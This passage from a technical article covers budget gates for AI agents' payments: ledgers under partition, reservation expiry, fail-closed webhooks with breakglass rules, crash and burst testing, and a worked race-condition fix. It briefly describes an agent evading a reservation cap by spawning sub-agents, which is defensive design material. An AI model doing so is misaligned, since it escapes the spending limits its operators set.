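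A central ledger is equivalent to the top row, with the side that can reach the ledger in place of the east. The company can move allotments between the two sides only while they are connected, because both have to take part. Neither side can use money that is in transit when the connection fails.

Permissions have the same problem. If Ana withdraws a grant in the west during the outage, the withdrawal doesn't reach the eastern copy. That copy can either refuse every action that needs the grant or accept short-lived permits issued before the outage, such as Santos-Grueiro's, which can remain valid after the grant is withdrawn.

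### What refusals cost

Allotments can leave money with workers that don't need it. If ten workers each have $10, the gate refuses one that needs $12 even though the other nine hold $90. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing money according to expected demand, keeping small reserves in several places and rebalancing before a planned disconnection. A wrong forecast causes more refusals but no overspending, because the allotments still total no more than the budget. Cautious price estimates make the shortage worse. Khan's default reservations were typically several times the actual cost.

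Unresolved payments also lock up money. If an organization makes *n* payments a day with an average reservation of *m* dollars, a fraction *q* have unknown outcomes, and each of those takes *T* days to resolve, the average amount locked is

*L* = *nqmT*

If there are 1,000 payments a day averaging $20, and 1% take two days to resolve, $400 is locked at any time. If one more payment a day never gets an answer, the locked total also grows by $20 a day until an administrator writes some of it off. Halving the resolution time halves the $400, so for large payments it's worth choosing a service that reports outcomes quickly. Zhu and Wang recommend showing the locked amounts beside the remaining balance, so that owners don't mistake them for savings.

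A faulty agent can stay within its budget and still block other agents by reserving all the money in a shared pool for payments it never completes. The ledger prevents overspending but not this, so the remedy is a separate cap on open reservations. If each sub-agent may have at most $10 reserved or unresolved, one faulty sub-agent can tie up only a tenth of a $100 budget. An agent could get around this cap by creating more sub-agents, so Zhu and Wang also recommend limiting delegation depth and request rate, and having a person review large or long-unresolved payments.

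The most serious drawback of failing closed is that operators may turn the gate off. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* recounts an outage in which a webhook set to fail closed stopped working. Kubernetes then rejected every change the webhook was meant to check, including the changes needed to restart it. The operator has to bypass the gate to recover, and may be reluctant to turn it back on.

Kubernetes advises operators to exempt a webhook's own components from its checks. It also warns about pairs of webhooks that check each other, because neither can start if both fail at once. Its example of a "breakglass" rule for emergencies lets specially authorized users skip a webhook while it stays active for everyone else.

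A payment gate could have a similar rule for a few named people, but never for agents. Emergency payments would still need to go into the ledger, or at least into a list that someone copies into the ledger later. Otherwise, the gate would resume with too high a balance and could approve payments with money that was already spent.

### Reservations that expire

The ledger could set a timer that cancels the reservation and makes the $60 available again if the payment hasn't finished after ten minutes. Whether this is safe depends on where the request is when the timer ends.

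Expiring a request is safe if it hasn't left the gate and never can. The ledger has to mark the request as permanently unsendable in the same transaction that returns the money. A worker that resumes later will find the mark and be unable to send the payment.

Expiry is unsafe once the request may have been sent, because a timeout doesn't show whether the service made the payment. A longer timer makes a late payment less likely but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

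A deadline inside the request helps if the service enforces it. After the deadline, plus an allowance for differences between clocks, the service will not accept any new copy of the payment. But it may have accepted one earlier, so the gate must still check before it returns the money, as it does for a blockchain transfer.

A card hold can expire on its own because the bank that placed it also decides whether to honor a later charge. An agent's ledger rarely has that control over an outside service. So when the timer runs out on a payment that may have been sent, the gate should query the service and, if it gets no answer, alert a person.

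### Bursts, pauses and process kills

A burst test sends many requests at once when the budget covers only one. The tester should count payments at the sink, because a faulty gate's own ledger may look correct. A burst can also miss a flaw by chance. In Ling and colleagues' burst test, the shop delivered twice for one payment in only 6% of rounds. At that rate, ten rounds have a 54% chance of missing the flaw, and it takes 75 rounds to have a 99% chance of seeing it.

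A tester can leave less to chance by pausing a worker after its check, changing one thing the check relied on, and letting the worker continue. The change might be a different amount, a withdrawn grant, a purchase by another worker, or an earlier use of the same approval. A sound gate refuses the action, or carries out the approved version if only the request changed. The pause has to come after the last check outside the sink, or a later check may catch the change and hide the gap.

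Process kills test recovery. For each payment, the tester stops the software just before and just after every saved change, then restarts it. Zhu and Wang's list of crash points implies these results:

| When the process dies | What the ledger should do after a restart |
|---|---|
| Before it saves the reservation | Hold no money |
| After it saves the reservation, before the request can leave | Return the money, or continue with the same request |
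| After the request can leave, before it does | Keep the money charged until the service confirms what happened |
| After the service pays, before the reply arrives | Keep the money charged, then record one payment |
| After the receipt arrives, before the ledger saves it | Record the same payment once |

A separate program should check the saved records after every step, because a later correction can hide a temporary overspend. Like Zhu and Wang's checker, it should share no code with the gate, so that one programming mistake is less likely to affect both. The tester should also run the checking program on a deliberately broken gate to confirm that it can find a fault.

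The tester should test outages separately by stopping the ledger and the policy service in turn, then slowing each one until it exceeds its timeout, and by sending requests while the gate is restarting. The tester should also check that legitimate payments go through once everything is working again, since a gate that refused everything would pass every other test.

### A schedule that exposes a faulty gate

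Suppose a gate reserves money atomically and has a cleanup job that releases reservations older than ten minutes. The job's designer knows that expiry is unsafe for payments that have left, so the job first checks that the payment is unsent:

```
state = SELECT state FROM reservations WHERE id = 'r-17'
if state = 'reserved':

-- the test pauses here
    begin transaction
        UPDATE reservations SET state = 'released' WHERE id = 'r-17'
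        UPDATE budgets SET available = available + 60 WHERE id = 7
    commit
```

Worker A has reserved Ana's last $60 but has been slow to send the payment:

| Event | Available | State of r-17 | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job finds that r-17 is unsent, and the test pauses the job | $0 | reserved | $0 |
| Worker A marks r-17 as sent and pays | $0 | sent | $60 |
| The test resumes the job, which releases r-17 | $60 | released | $60 |
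| Worker B reserves $60 and pays | $0 | released | $120 |

The gate would pass an ordinary burst test, because simultaneous reservations can't exceed the budget. The flaw is a check-to-use gap in the cleanup job. The repair is to test the state and change it in one command:

```
begin transaction
    UPDATE reservations SET state = 'released'
    WHERE  id = 'r-17' AND state = 'reserved'
    if a row changed:
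        UPDATE budgets SET available = available + 60 WHERE id = 7
commit
```

When the test runs again, the job finds that r-17 is no longer in the "reserved" state and returns nothing. Worker A's change from "reserved" to "sent" needs the same kind of condition, so that the worker can't send a payment after the job has released the money.

### Trying every order in a small model

A tester has to guess where to put a pause, but a model checker can try every order of events. In a model of the faulty gate, the job has two steps, reading the state and releasing the money, and worker A has one, which marks the payment as sent and pays. If worker A's step already has the right condition, there are three possible orders:

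- Worker A pays, then the job reads and does nothing.
- The job reads and releases the money, then worker A finds the reservation gone and stops.
- The job reads, worker A pays, and the job releases money that is already spent.

Only the last order fails, and an ordinary test might never produce it. Two workers with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, but three workers with four steps each can interleave in 34,650. Model checkers save work by detecting when different orders lead to the same state. In Zhu and Wang's settlement model, fewer than a third of the 54,477 states the checker generated were distinct.

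A small model is often enough to expose these failures because many need only two workers and one unit of money. But the model must include the event that triggers the failure. For example, if it has no late payments, refunding after a timeout will look safe. It must also allow legitimate work, so Zhu and Wang confirmed that their model could still complete a valid merger of two budgets.

Model checking tests the gate's design, not the program that implements it. When the checker finds an order of steps that fails, the tester can reproduce it in the real gate by forcing pauses, and rerun that test after every code change.
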